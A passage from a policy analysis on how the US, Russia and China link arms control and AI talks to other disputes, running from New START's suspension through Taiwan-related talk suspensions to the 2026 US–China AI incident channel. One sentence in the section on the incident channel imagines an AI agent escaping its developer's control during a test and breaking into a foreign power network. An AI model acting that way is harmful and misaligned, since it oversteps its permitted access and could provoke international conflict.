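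Russia also had reasons to keep the limits. Podvig notes that New START left the United States able to double its deployed strategic warheads. Russia had since acquired a similar capability, but it was already almost at the limit and was spending heavily on the war. A Russian buildup would have given Washington a reason to do the same.

The loss of inspections and data made it much harder for the United States to know exactly how many warheads Russia had deployed. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials had high confidence that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. The department could not certify Russia's compliance, though it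 did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American national security.

The department also conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty. Even with both, inspectors could easily have missed a few extra warheads. The larger loss was probably the declared figures, because without them the United States no longer had a Russian number to check.

### Sullivan's offer and the Russian reply

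On June 2, 2023, the day after the new American measures, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered to discuss nuclear arms control with Russia "without preconditions". He cited the Cold War, when the superpowers kept nuclear risks separate from their other disputes, and said the two governments should not put off talks until they had resolved every dispute. He wanted to discuss what would replace New START after 2026.

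This reversed Washington's position. In February 2022 Washington had halted the dialogue because of the invasion of Ukraine, and in September it had made talks on a new treaty depend on inspections. It now dropped both conditions, although Russian troops were still in Ukraine and inspectors were still shut out.

Russia had already set its own conditions in February 2023, when the Foreign Ministry said the suspension could be reversed only if Washington worked toward a general de-escalation. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, said the United States would have to abandon its hostile policy toward Russia. By December Moscow had turned Sullivan down, arguing that arms control belonged with a broader set of security issues. According to Podvig, its position apparently included changing security arrangements to limit NATO's activities in Europe.

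The fullest Russian case for refusing is *Against Compartmentalization* (2023), published by PIR Center, a Moscow research group that specializes in nuclear policy. Evgeny Buzhinskiy, a retired general who had worked on arms control treaties, wrote it with Vladimir Orlov and Sergey Semenov. They argued that Russia's main danger was a confrontation on its borders that could grow into a major war, and that the number of American warheads was only part of the threat. In their view, limiting warheads while NATO kept expanding would leave that main danger in place.

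They also rejected Sullivan's Cold War comparison. They argued that the superpowers had needed separate nuclear talks then because at first they had no rules. By 2023 Russia and the United States had launch notifications, working crisis centers and New START's ceilings, which still guided both sides during the suspension. Russia therefore had little to gain, in their view, from "dialogue for the sake of dialogue".

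Third, they argued that the Cold War had ended in a Soviet defeat, and that treating security issues separately had not stopped NATO from approaching Russia's borders or saved the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty or the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. They doubted that any American administration would keep its agreements.

Parts of this argument are stronger than others. The United States did leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. The Soviet Union had said that such a withdrawal would be a reason to leave START I, but Russia stayed in START I and went on to negotiate another agreement. Russia itself suspended the treaty on conventional forces. The claim that existing rules made talks unnecessary also depended on the United States continuing to respect New START, which had little more than two years left.

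The PIR Center writers also said that the proper forums for decisions had been blocked for political reasons, "and not by us". Moscow had a point, since the United States had stopped the strategic stability dialogue first, citing the war. But Russia had raised its demands about NATO in that dialogue before the invasion, and it chose to invade. Washington also kept talks on a successor separate from the existing treaty. It continued to exchange data and offered inspections for a year, while Russia withheld cooperation that the treaty required.

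Podvig is skeptical about compartmentalization for a different reason. He thinks it worked during the Cold War only in a narrow sense, and that every successful agreement came with some improvement in relations. In his view, arms control mattered to Moscow mostly because it acknowledged Russia as an equal, so the Kremlin was unlikely to return to negotiations while it believed the West would not acknowledge its interests, whatever the military value of a treaty. This fits SALT I (1972) and the INF Treaty (1987), which both came during wider improvements in relations, although each time the two sides were still arming opposing forces in a war. His view does not explain why New START worked for six years after Crimea, which suggests that a hostile relationship does less damage to an agreement already in force than to negotiations for a new one.

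### Putin's offer and the treaty's expiry

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same and did not otherwise upset the strategic balance. He did not mention inspections. He also set no condition about Ukraine, although he could have cited the Ukrainian drone attack in June that destroyed or damaged several Russian strategic bombers, which the treaty counted.

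Trump, who had returned to the presidency in January, told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving Russia and the United States with no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Trump said he wanted a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that included China.

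The two governments may have reached an informal understanding. Lewis and Stein's podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), recorded two days after the expiry, mentioned a reported "handshake deal" in which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a future agreement. Any such deal produced no new limits. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

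Each government blamed the other for the treaty's expiry. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said it had lapsed because Washington was ready to use its capacity for a nuclear buildup, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). American officials wanted China included because its arsenal was growing, and China refused, saying the two larger nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first.

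Russia's conditions for a full dialogue remained political and vague. In June 2026 Ryabkov said he had seen signs that the United States was interested in discussing some aspects of strategic stability. But a full dialogue, he said, required a change in American policy toward Russia, among other things, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). In October he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026). At the Doha Forum, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov doubted that returning to the old agreements would be useful and again brought up Britain and France, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*. American negotiators could have offered to discuss the British and French arsenals, but they could not change American policy toward Russia.

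### The three leaders in Shenzhen

Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026, for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The last repeats the sentence Reagan and Gorbachev issued after their 1985 summit, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three countries also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

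Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. The declaration contained no limits or inspections and left out the war in Ukraine. Putin said that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

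The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He thought the declaration could be a starting point, but said nuclear risks could not be considered apart from the other factors that affect strategic stability. He called this an "irrevocable" part of Russia's position, Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях* reported.

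Some smaller steps may still be possible. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that Russia and the United States still carry out risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, and suggests extending their practice of announcing missile launches to include China. Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China. A more ambitious proposal is a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the figure in New START, which China would be unlikely to reach. Without verification, though, the limit could become unstable.

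### Whether suspension helped Russia in Ukraine

On the day of Putin's speech, Heather Williams, an arms control specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought that Russia had probably tried to use New START to make the United States stop supporting Ukraine, and had failed. Later events supported her view. Less than a week after the speech, Mallory Stewart, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that Putin's decision only showed how important it was to stand behind Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023 and longer-range missiles that autumn. In April 2024 Congress approved about $61 billion in new funding related to Ukraine, and that November Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American longer-range missiles into Russia.

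American policy became more favorable to Moscow after Trump took office in 2025. By the time of the Shenzhen summit, he had rejected new sanctions on Russia, and disruptions in satellite support had hampered Ukraine's drones, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. But the change followed an American election, almost two years after the suspension, and Trump had long been skeptical of aid to Ukraine. No evidence suggests that he changed policy to get inspectors back into Russian bases, or even asked for their return.

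Fear of nuclear war made Biden cautious about sending Ukraine some weapons, and that caution may have helped Russia. But it began in the first days of the invasion, when Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert, and it eased after Russia suspended New START.

Russia probably gained some wartime secrecy about its bases, but it gave up its visits to American bases. That loss mattered less to Moscow than it would have to Washington, because the United States publishes much more about its nuclear forces. The United States released its treaty totals in May 2023 even though Russia had given nothing in return.

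## China's suspensions of talks over Taiwan

China has stopped talks with the United States at least five times since 1999, usually over Taiwan. Beijing claims the self-governing island of 23 million people, and the United States sells it weapons. China has never had an arms treaty with the United States that it could suspend, as Russia did with New START.

The table covers four of these suspensions and the 2001 aircraft collision, after which it was mainly Washington that cut contacts. The months are counted from the suspension or collision to the next meeting. Beijing also halted military exchanges for about four months after an American arms sale in October 2008.

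| Trigger | Channels closed | Months to the next meeting |
|---|---|---|
| American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | High-level military exchanges, arms control talks, human rights dialogue | Defense talks 8, arms control 14, human rights 29 |
| Collision of a Chinese fighter and a US surveillance aircraft, April 2001 | No general suspension by Beijing; Washington cut most military contacts | Maritime safety talks 5, defense talks 20 |
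| US arms sale to Taiwan worth $6.4 billion, January 2010 | Military exchanges, vice-ministerial talks on security and arms control | Maritime safety talks 8, defense talks 10 |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Three sets of military talks, climate talks, four kinds of police and legal cooperation | Defense talks 17, maritime safety talks 20, theater commanders 25 |
| US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | A second round of arms control consultations | No second round announced by November 2026; other nuclear contacts after 19 |

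After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, Beijing had demands that Washington could meet. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists. Chinese leaders doubted the U.S. explanation that it was a mistake, but they wanted an apology and compensation. President Bill Clinton apologized, and in December his government agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy, on top of $4.5 million for the victims. Defense talks resumed the next month.

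The 2010 arms sale to Taiwan went ahead, but Beijing still reopened the military channels within a year, shortly before President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington in January 2011. Beijing had suspended meetings between officers and vice-ministers but kept those between leaders. Hu attended Obama's nuclear security summit in April 2010, less than three months after his government suspended military exchanges.

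### August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, landed in Taiwan on August 2, 2022. President Biden had said publicly that the American military thought the trip was a bad idea, but a president cannot give the Speaker orders. China held live-fire exercises around the island, and on August 5 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a list of eight countermeasures, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022).

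Beijing cancelled the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between defense officials and talks between theater commanders, the officers who run each side's forces in the region. It also cancelled meetings under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where officers discuss how their ships and aircraft behave near each other. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on repatriating illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal matters, transnational crime and narcotics.

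Washington probably valued most of these talks more than Beijing did. For example, it wanted China's help in controlling the chemicals that traffickers turn into fentanyl. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, complained that stopping the climate talks "punishes the world".

A Chinese defense ministry spokesman called the measures "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate", China Daily reported. "Moderate" was partly fair, since Beijing cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement but left the agreement in force, and embassies and military attachés kept working. Three weeks after publishing the list, China agreed to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Refusing would have exposed those companies to removal from American stock exchanges, which would have hurt China more than cancelling a meeting of commanders.

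Some contact returned quickly. Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali in November 2022 and agreed to resume climate talks, and the two defense ministers met in Cambodia a week later. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call the same day, but the Chinese defense ministry refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue. A month later China appointed a defense minister, Li Shangfu, whom the United States had sanctioned in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. Beijing would not let him hold formal talks with Austin while the sanctions stood, and Washington did not lift them. Xi removed that obstacle when he dismissed Li in October for unrelated reasons.

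Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on November 15, 2023, and agreed to restore the three military channels and cooperation on narcotics. The defense policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the maritime meetings in April. The theater commanders did not speak until September, which was 25 months after Beijing cancelled their talks. In the meantime, the United States approved several arms sales to Taiwan, and it made no public concession on Taiwan in return for restoring the channels.

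Even then, the military channels remained fragile. In November 2024 Li's successor, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, the first such breakdown in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). China blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. Days earlier, Xi had agreed with Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Beijing was again refusing to meet a defense secretary while reaching agreements with the president.

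### July 2024

The 2022 list did not include arms control because there were no talks to suspend; the previous round had been in 2019. In June 2023, Jake Sullivan offered to discuss nuclear weapons with both China and Russia without preconditions, and Beijing accepted a meeting. American and Chinese officials held consultations on arms control and nonproliferation in Washington on November 6, 2023. The Americans pushed for more openness about China's arsenal and for steps to reduce the risk of war. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, the talks reportedly made little progress.

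By the summer of 2024, American officials were complaining that China had declined another round of talks and had not replied properly to their suggestions. When a Chinese state news agency asked about this on July 17, the spokesman Lin Jian said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He said that China had therefore decided to "hold off" on a new round and that the United States was fully responsible. Beijing was willing to keep communicating, he said, but Washington had to respect China's core interests and create the conditions for dialogue.

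The sales were not especially large. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that the United States had announced since the November talks, for electronics, aircraft parts and drones. Together they were worth a little over $1 billion, and such approvals do not always lead to contracts. Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan that April. Five days before Lin spoke, Beijing had sanctioned six American arms companies and five executives over recent sales.

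The State Department called the decision unfortunate and said it undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely. It also accused China of choosing "to follow Russia's lead", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The comparison was fair in that both governments refused to separate nuclear weapons from their other disputes with Washington. But Russia had broken a treaty obligation by shutting out inspectors, and China had no obligation to attend the meeting it declined.

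Taiwan was probably not the whole reason for the suspension. Beijing had long resisted nuclear negotiations, arguing that its arsenal was much smaller. It also waited until July to announce its objection publicly, although Washington had approved the first of the four arms packages in December. The theater commanders' call went ahead that September despite the sales. But Beijing had also stopped arms control talks in 1999 and 2010, when it was under less pressure to disclose anything. Most likely, Beijing was angry about the sales and showed it by giving up the talks it valued least.

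China continued some nuclear risk reduction. In September 2024, two months after Lin's announcement, it notified the United States before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. It gave notice again before another Pacific test in 2026.

### Whether the nuclear talks have resumed

By November 2026 neither the United States nor China had announced a second round of the 2023 consultations, but their officials were talking about nuclear weapons again. After New START expired in February 2026, an American official said that the United States had held a "preparatory" meeting with China in Washington and would meet a Chinese delegation in Geneva, according to The Straits Times' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*. Beijing's spokeswoman was more cautious, saying only that China's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, a United Nations-backed body, was ready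 to exchange views with every country there, junge Welt's *Laut USA Gespräche zu »New START« in Genf* (2026) reported.

News emerged in October that American and Chinese officials had been informally discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*, which cited CNN. The Chinese side had raised the idea. The discussions covered American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, and Washington was open to including test sites. Officials had mostly talked on the sidelines of meetings of the Security Council's five permanent members and had agreed on nothing. The Shenzhen declaration in November set no date for anything more formal.

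These contacts are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Lin's conditions. In December 2025, two months before the Geneva meeting, the United States approved more than $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, about ten times the total that had supposedly spoiled the atmosphere in 2024. Bereziuk reports in *The US has suspended arms sales to Taiwan* that Beijing responded with sanctions on 20 American defense companies and ten individuals, and with military exercises around Taiwan. Beijing still went ahead with the Geneva meeting and then a summit in May. Trump's relations with Xi were warmer than Biden's had been, and Beijing may have cared more about that than about the dollar value of the weapons.

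### Talks without limits behind them

In all these cases Beijing withheld talks, the first of the four layers. In February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China's arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations and no controls", according to AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree* (2026). He was making a case against China, but he was right that no agreement with Washington capped China's arsenal or opened it to inspectors.

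This record therefore does not show whether Beijing would shut out inspectors or exceed an arms limit because of a dispute over Taiwan. The audit agreement of August 2022 suggests that Beijing will admit American inspectors during a dispute when refusing would be expensive. This is weak evidence about weapons inspections, since auditors' files are much less sensitive than missile bases. China also receives international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has not turned them away over Taiwan, but they do not work for the US government.

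### Why Beijing wants the atmosphere first

American officials usually present talks as a tool for managing a bad relationship, while Chinese officials more often treat them as dependent on a good enough relationship. This is why Chinese officials emphasize "atmosphere", the word the defense ministry used about the balloon in 2023 and the foreign ministry used about arms control in 2024. In this view, Washington cannot arm Taiwan, the other side in what Beijing regards as an unfinished civil war, and still expect China to discuss its warheads.

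Taiwan also ranks above other disputes for Beijing, which calls it a core interest, meaning one on which it says it will not compromise. Xin Qiang, who directs the Centre for Taiwan Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Buckley and Chang Chien in *Diplomatic gambit* that it was the only issue that could make relations "break down completely or erupt in conflict". If he is right, a nuclear dialogue that excludes Taiwan omits the most likely cause of a nuclear war. The PIR Center writers made much the same argument about NATO and Ukraine.

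Beijing also believes that Washington has broken its word. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. China reads this as a binding commitment and cited the communiqué to justify its sanctions of July 2024 (Lin, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024*, 2024). Lendon reports in *How do US arms sales to Taiwan work* (2026) that American officials say they never agreed to a date for ending the sales or to consult Beijing about them. Under the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979, the United States shall provide Taiwan with defensive arms. A president can delay or shrink the sales but cannot promise to end them without Congress, so no administration could fully satisfy Beijing.

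Finally, Chinese officials and scholars have argued that crisis channels encourage risk-taking, comparing them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, while Chinese forces rarely come near the American mainland. Making these encounters safer therefore also makes American patrols less risky, and Beijing would prefer the patrols to stop. Li Shangfu told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. Similar reasoning applies to nuclear transparency. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, and American uncertainty about their number and location gives China some protection against a first strike.

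Austin gave the American answer at the same conference: "Dialogue is not a reward. It is a necessity." Collisions and misread signals are most dangerous when the two governments are already angry, which is when Beijing tends to close the channels. After the 2001 collision, the American ambassador tried for hours to reach senior Chinese officials who could tell him what had happened to the 24 crew members on Hainan island.

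The evidence on risk is mixed. The Pentagon counted more than 180 dangerous Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade, and reported fewer after the leaders restored the channels in November 2023. But the rise began almost a year before Pelosi's visit, so the suspension did not cause it. The later fall may not be due to the talks either, since Xi could have ordered his pilots to be more careful without them. The evidence also doesn't support the seat-belt argument that talks encourage Washington to take more risks. American warships sailed through the Taiwan Strait in late August 2022, weeks after Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings, so closing the channel did not make Washington noticeably more cautious.

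Beijing is also more selective than its warnings suggest. The Chinese commentator Bi Dianlong told RIA Novosti's Chinese-language sister service that his government had not cut off all exchanges even over worse provocations than arms sales. He said this was because it prefers to settle differences through dialogue. Self-interest explains the restraint at least as well, since Beijing also wants to protect trade and leaders' visits.

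### American linkages

Washington has also made contact with China depend on Chinese conduct. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, President George H. W. Bush suspended military exchanges and arms sales, and the ban on arms sales is still in place. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had officials review military contacts case by case, and few went ahead for some time. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise because of Chinese deployments on disputed islands in the South China Sea. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese balloon had flown over the United States. He went in June.

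A 1999 US law permanently restricts military contacts with China. It bars the Pentagon from exchanges that would expose the Chinese military to any of a dozen sensitive subjects, including nuclear operations and surveillance, if this would create a risk to national security. The law is not quite linkage, because Congress was worried about what Chinese officers might learn, and better Chinese behavior elsewhere would not lift it. Even so, Chinese officials have long called it an obstacle to better military relations, along with the arms sales and the patrols.

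The largest American linkage with China in 2026 concerned Taiwan itself. In the summer of 2025 Trump had refused to approve more than $400 million in military aid for the island because he wanted a trade deal and a meeting with Xi, according to Bereziuk. After the $11 billion sale that December, Xi warned him by telephone in February against further deliveries. A second package, worth $14 billion and including Patriot missiles, was awaiting Trump's approval when he visited Beijing in May. Mint's *Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing* reported that on his return he said he had discussed it with Xi, although the United States had assured Taiwan in 1982 that it would not consult Beijing on such sales. He called the package "a very good negotiating chip".

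In September Beijing told Washington that it would cancel Xi's visit to the White House if the United States approved new arms for Taiwan before then, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). Trump did not approve the package, and Xi visited on September 24. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might keep delaying the package because the two leaders had two more meetings planned that year.

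The threat probably had some effect, since Trump wanted the summits, but it was not the only reason for the delay. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told Congress in May that the Pentagon was making sure it had enough weapons for the war with Iran. In November, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister also mentioned that war, in NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*, and said approval could be just a matter of time. Still, withholding a summit seems to have given Beijing more leverage than withholding arms control talks had. Biden kept approving arms for Taiwan after July 2024, including a package of about $2 billion that October.

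Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, with the package still unsigned. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research group, did not expect an announcement for at least another month, according to Fakti's *Expert*. He thought it might come after the G20 summit that Xi was due to attend in Florida in December.

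## US–China talks on AI since 2024

The United States and China were already in a dispute over AI when they began to discuss its risks. In October 2022 the United States introduced export controls that use licensing rules to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and it tightened them in October 2023. Four weeks later Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, where they restored the military channels and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of AI. Officials had been working on dialogues about both AI and arms control since at least September, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US set up finance and economic discussion channels*.

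The table sets each official step beside the main disputes at the time.

| Step | What the two sides agreed or did | Disputes at the time | Did the talks stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Agreed to hold government talks on AI | New US chip controls | No |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Held the first meeting | Chip controls, new US tariffs | No, but the next session came 28 months later |
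| Lima, November 2024 | Affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Taiwan, suspended arms control talks | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreed to start a new dialogue | Alleged copying of US models, sanctions over Iranian oil, Taiwan | No |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Held a first exchange, agreed on an incident channel | Alleged copying of US models, Taiwan arms package | No |
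| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions, by the US account | New US chip rule | The leaders met |

### Geneva, May 2024

Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, even though Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods the same day.

Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) carried the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the two governments' meeting on AI. Yang Tao, head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. The ministry said the Chinese side had taken a "firm stance" on American restrictions in AI. It also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

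American accounts put more weight on chip export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Singer, who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the meeting made no meaningful progress because the two sides had come to discuss different things. He oversimplifies the Chinese delegation a little, since it also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. Still, a diplomat responsible for relations with America led it, which suggests that Beijing saw AI partly as one more subject in those relations.

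Whether China's request to ease the chip controls counts as linkage depends on what the talks were about. Washington saw them as talks about dangerous uses of AI models and treated the chip controls as a separate security measure. Beijing considered chips part of the subject, much as missile defenses had been part of SALT, because chips help determine how powerful each side's AI can become. The negotiators' authority does not settle the question, since the American delegation included the Commerce Department, which issues the chip rules, but easing them would have taken a decision by the president. Washington did not ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and Singer thinks it was right to refuse.

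### The statement on nuclear weapons

In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, China suspended its arms control consultations with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva meeting with producing this agreement. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise together in 2022.

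The statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons would have fitted naturally into the consultations that Beijing had stopped. Those consultations were between officials, and Beijing was still willing to discuss the subject between leaders. The promise was also easy to make, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to disclose anything or change a deployment. Outsiders can't check whether it is kept, since satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software a command post runs.

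The statement also leaves many questions unresolved. According to aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He would like the two countries to develop detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks, and to involve the other nuclear powers. Without such procedures, a military could use AI to sort warning data or suggest targets and still say that a human makes the decision.

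### The gap

Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and officials did not hold another session on AI until September 2026. The AI talks seem to have lapsed, since neither government announced a suspension like the one Beijing had announced for arms control talks.

Several events coincided with the pause in the AI talks, and it is hard to say which mattered most. In December 2024 the United States widened its chip controls, and China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons. A new American administration took over in January 2025, and the two countries fought a trade war for much of that year. In October 2025 they reached a truce in Kuala Lumpur that suspended some tariffs and other trade measures. The AI talks resumed only after this truce.

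The chip controls alone can't explain the gap, because they were in force both when the two sides met in Geneva and when they met again. The trade war and the change of president are more likely causes. Aisafetychina calls the gap a "two year freeze", which fairly describes the result, but there is no sign that either government withheld the AI talks as a punishment.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

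Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, after weeks of hostility, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The Treasury had sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing had ordered companies to ignore the sanctions. In a memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Two days before Trump landed, American prosecutors unsealed charges that a California mayor had acted as an illegal agent of the Chinese government.

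The leaders nevertheless agreed on an AI dialogue. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it on May 19, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and said the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together to govern the technology. He gave no agenda. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit described the wider aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

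Xi also raised Taiwan, and the readout by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the United States "must exercise extra caution" on the question. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and get Washington to restrain Taiwan. An AI dialogue suited these aims because a government that has just opened talks on AI may hesitate to tighten chip export controls. That would make the dialogue a form of positive linkage, although Beijing did not publicly make it depend on chips or Taiwan.

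Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the coming talks on AI one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. According to aisafetychina, he wanted them to stop powerful AI models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but Beijing never confirmed that timetable and they began after 18 weeks. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two sides were aiming to meet shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

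### The September agreement

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, in New York on September 20 and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* lists the concerns behind the proposal as cyberattacks, misuse of AI in biology, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure.

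US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides left the chip controls out of this conversation, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習會倒數4天！美中同意建立AI對話機制*. If he was right, it was a clear change from Geneva. But the same report describes a second AI dispute. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy some of its ability cheaply. Beijing denied this and warned that it would retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies.

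Xi visited the White House on September 24. The White House published its list of results late the next evening, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the AI agreement on September 26. Both governments described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, expected the next session by November, and announced a channel for communicating about incidents.

The two governments published separate texts, and the most visible difference was the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese announcement referred to a China–US AI dialogue and to "AI incidents". Two days later the Foreign Ministry was still using "artificial intelligence", though it had said it respected the American change of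 name, according to Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路*. The name matters little in itself, but the two governments could not agree in public on whether they had both accepted it.

Neither text defines an incident, names the agencies that would send and receive warnings, or specifies what a warning would contain. InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine, noted that the White House gave no date for the channel to start.

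These gaps matter because the channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, warned before the Beijing summit that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. If an American company lost control of an AI agent during a test and the agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might well see an American attack. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if American officials knew what had happened, knew whom to tell, and were willing to admit it, and if Chinese officials believed them. A missile launch notice is much simpler, because the government that sends it has planned the launch and the other side can watch the missile fly.

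Trump played down the agreement, saying on September 26 that the United States would not share its advances in AI because "we are leading by a lot", VietNamNet reported. He added that he and Xi had spent little time on the subject, most of it on the new name. A reporter asked Guo whether the agreement was closer to American ideas, since Beijing had long favored a broad, multilateral approach. Guo answered that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but was also willing to talk to the United States directly. Zaobao noted that Reuters and the New York Times had both described the narrow focus on incidents as closer to what Washington wanted.

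### Who runs the dialogue

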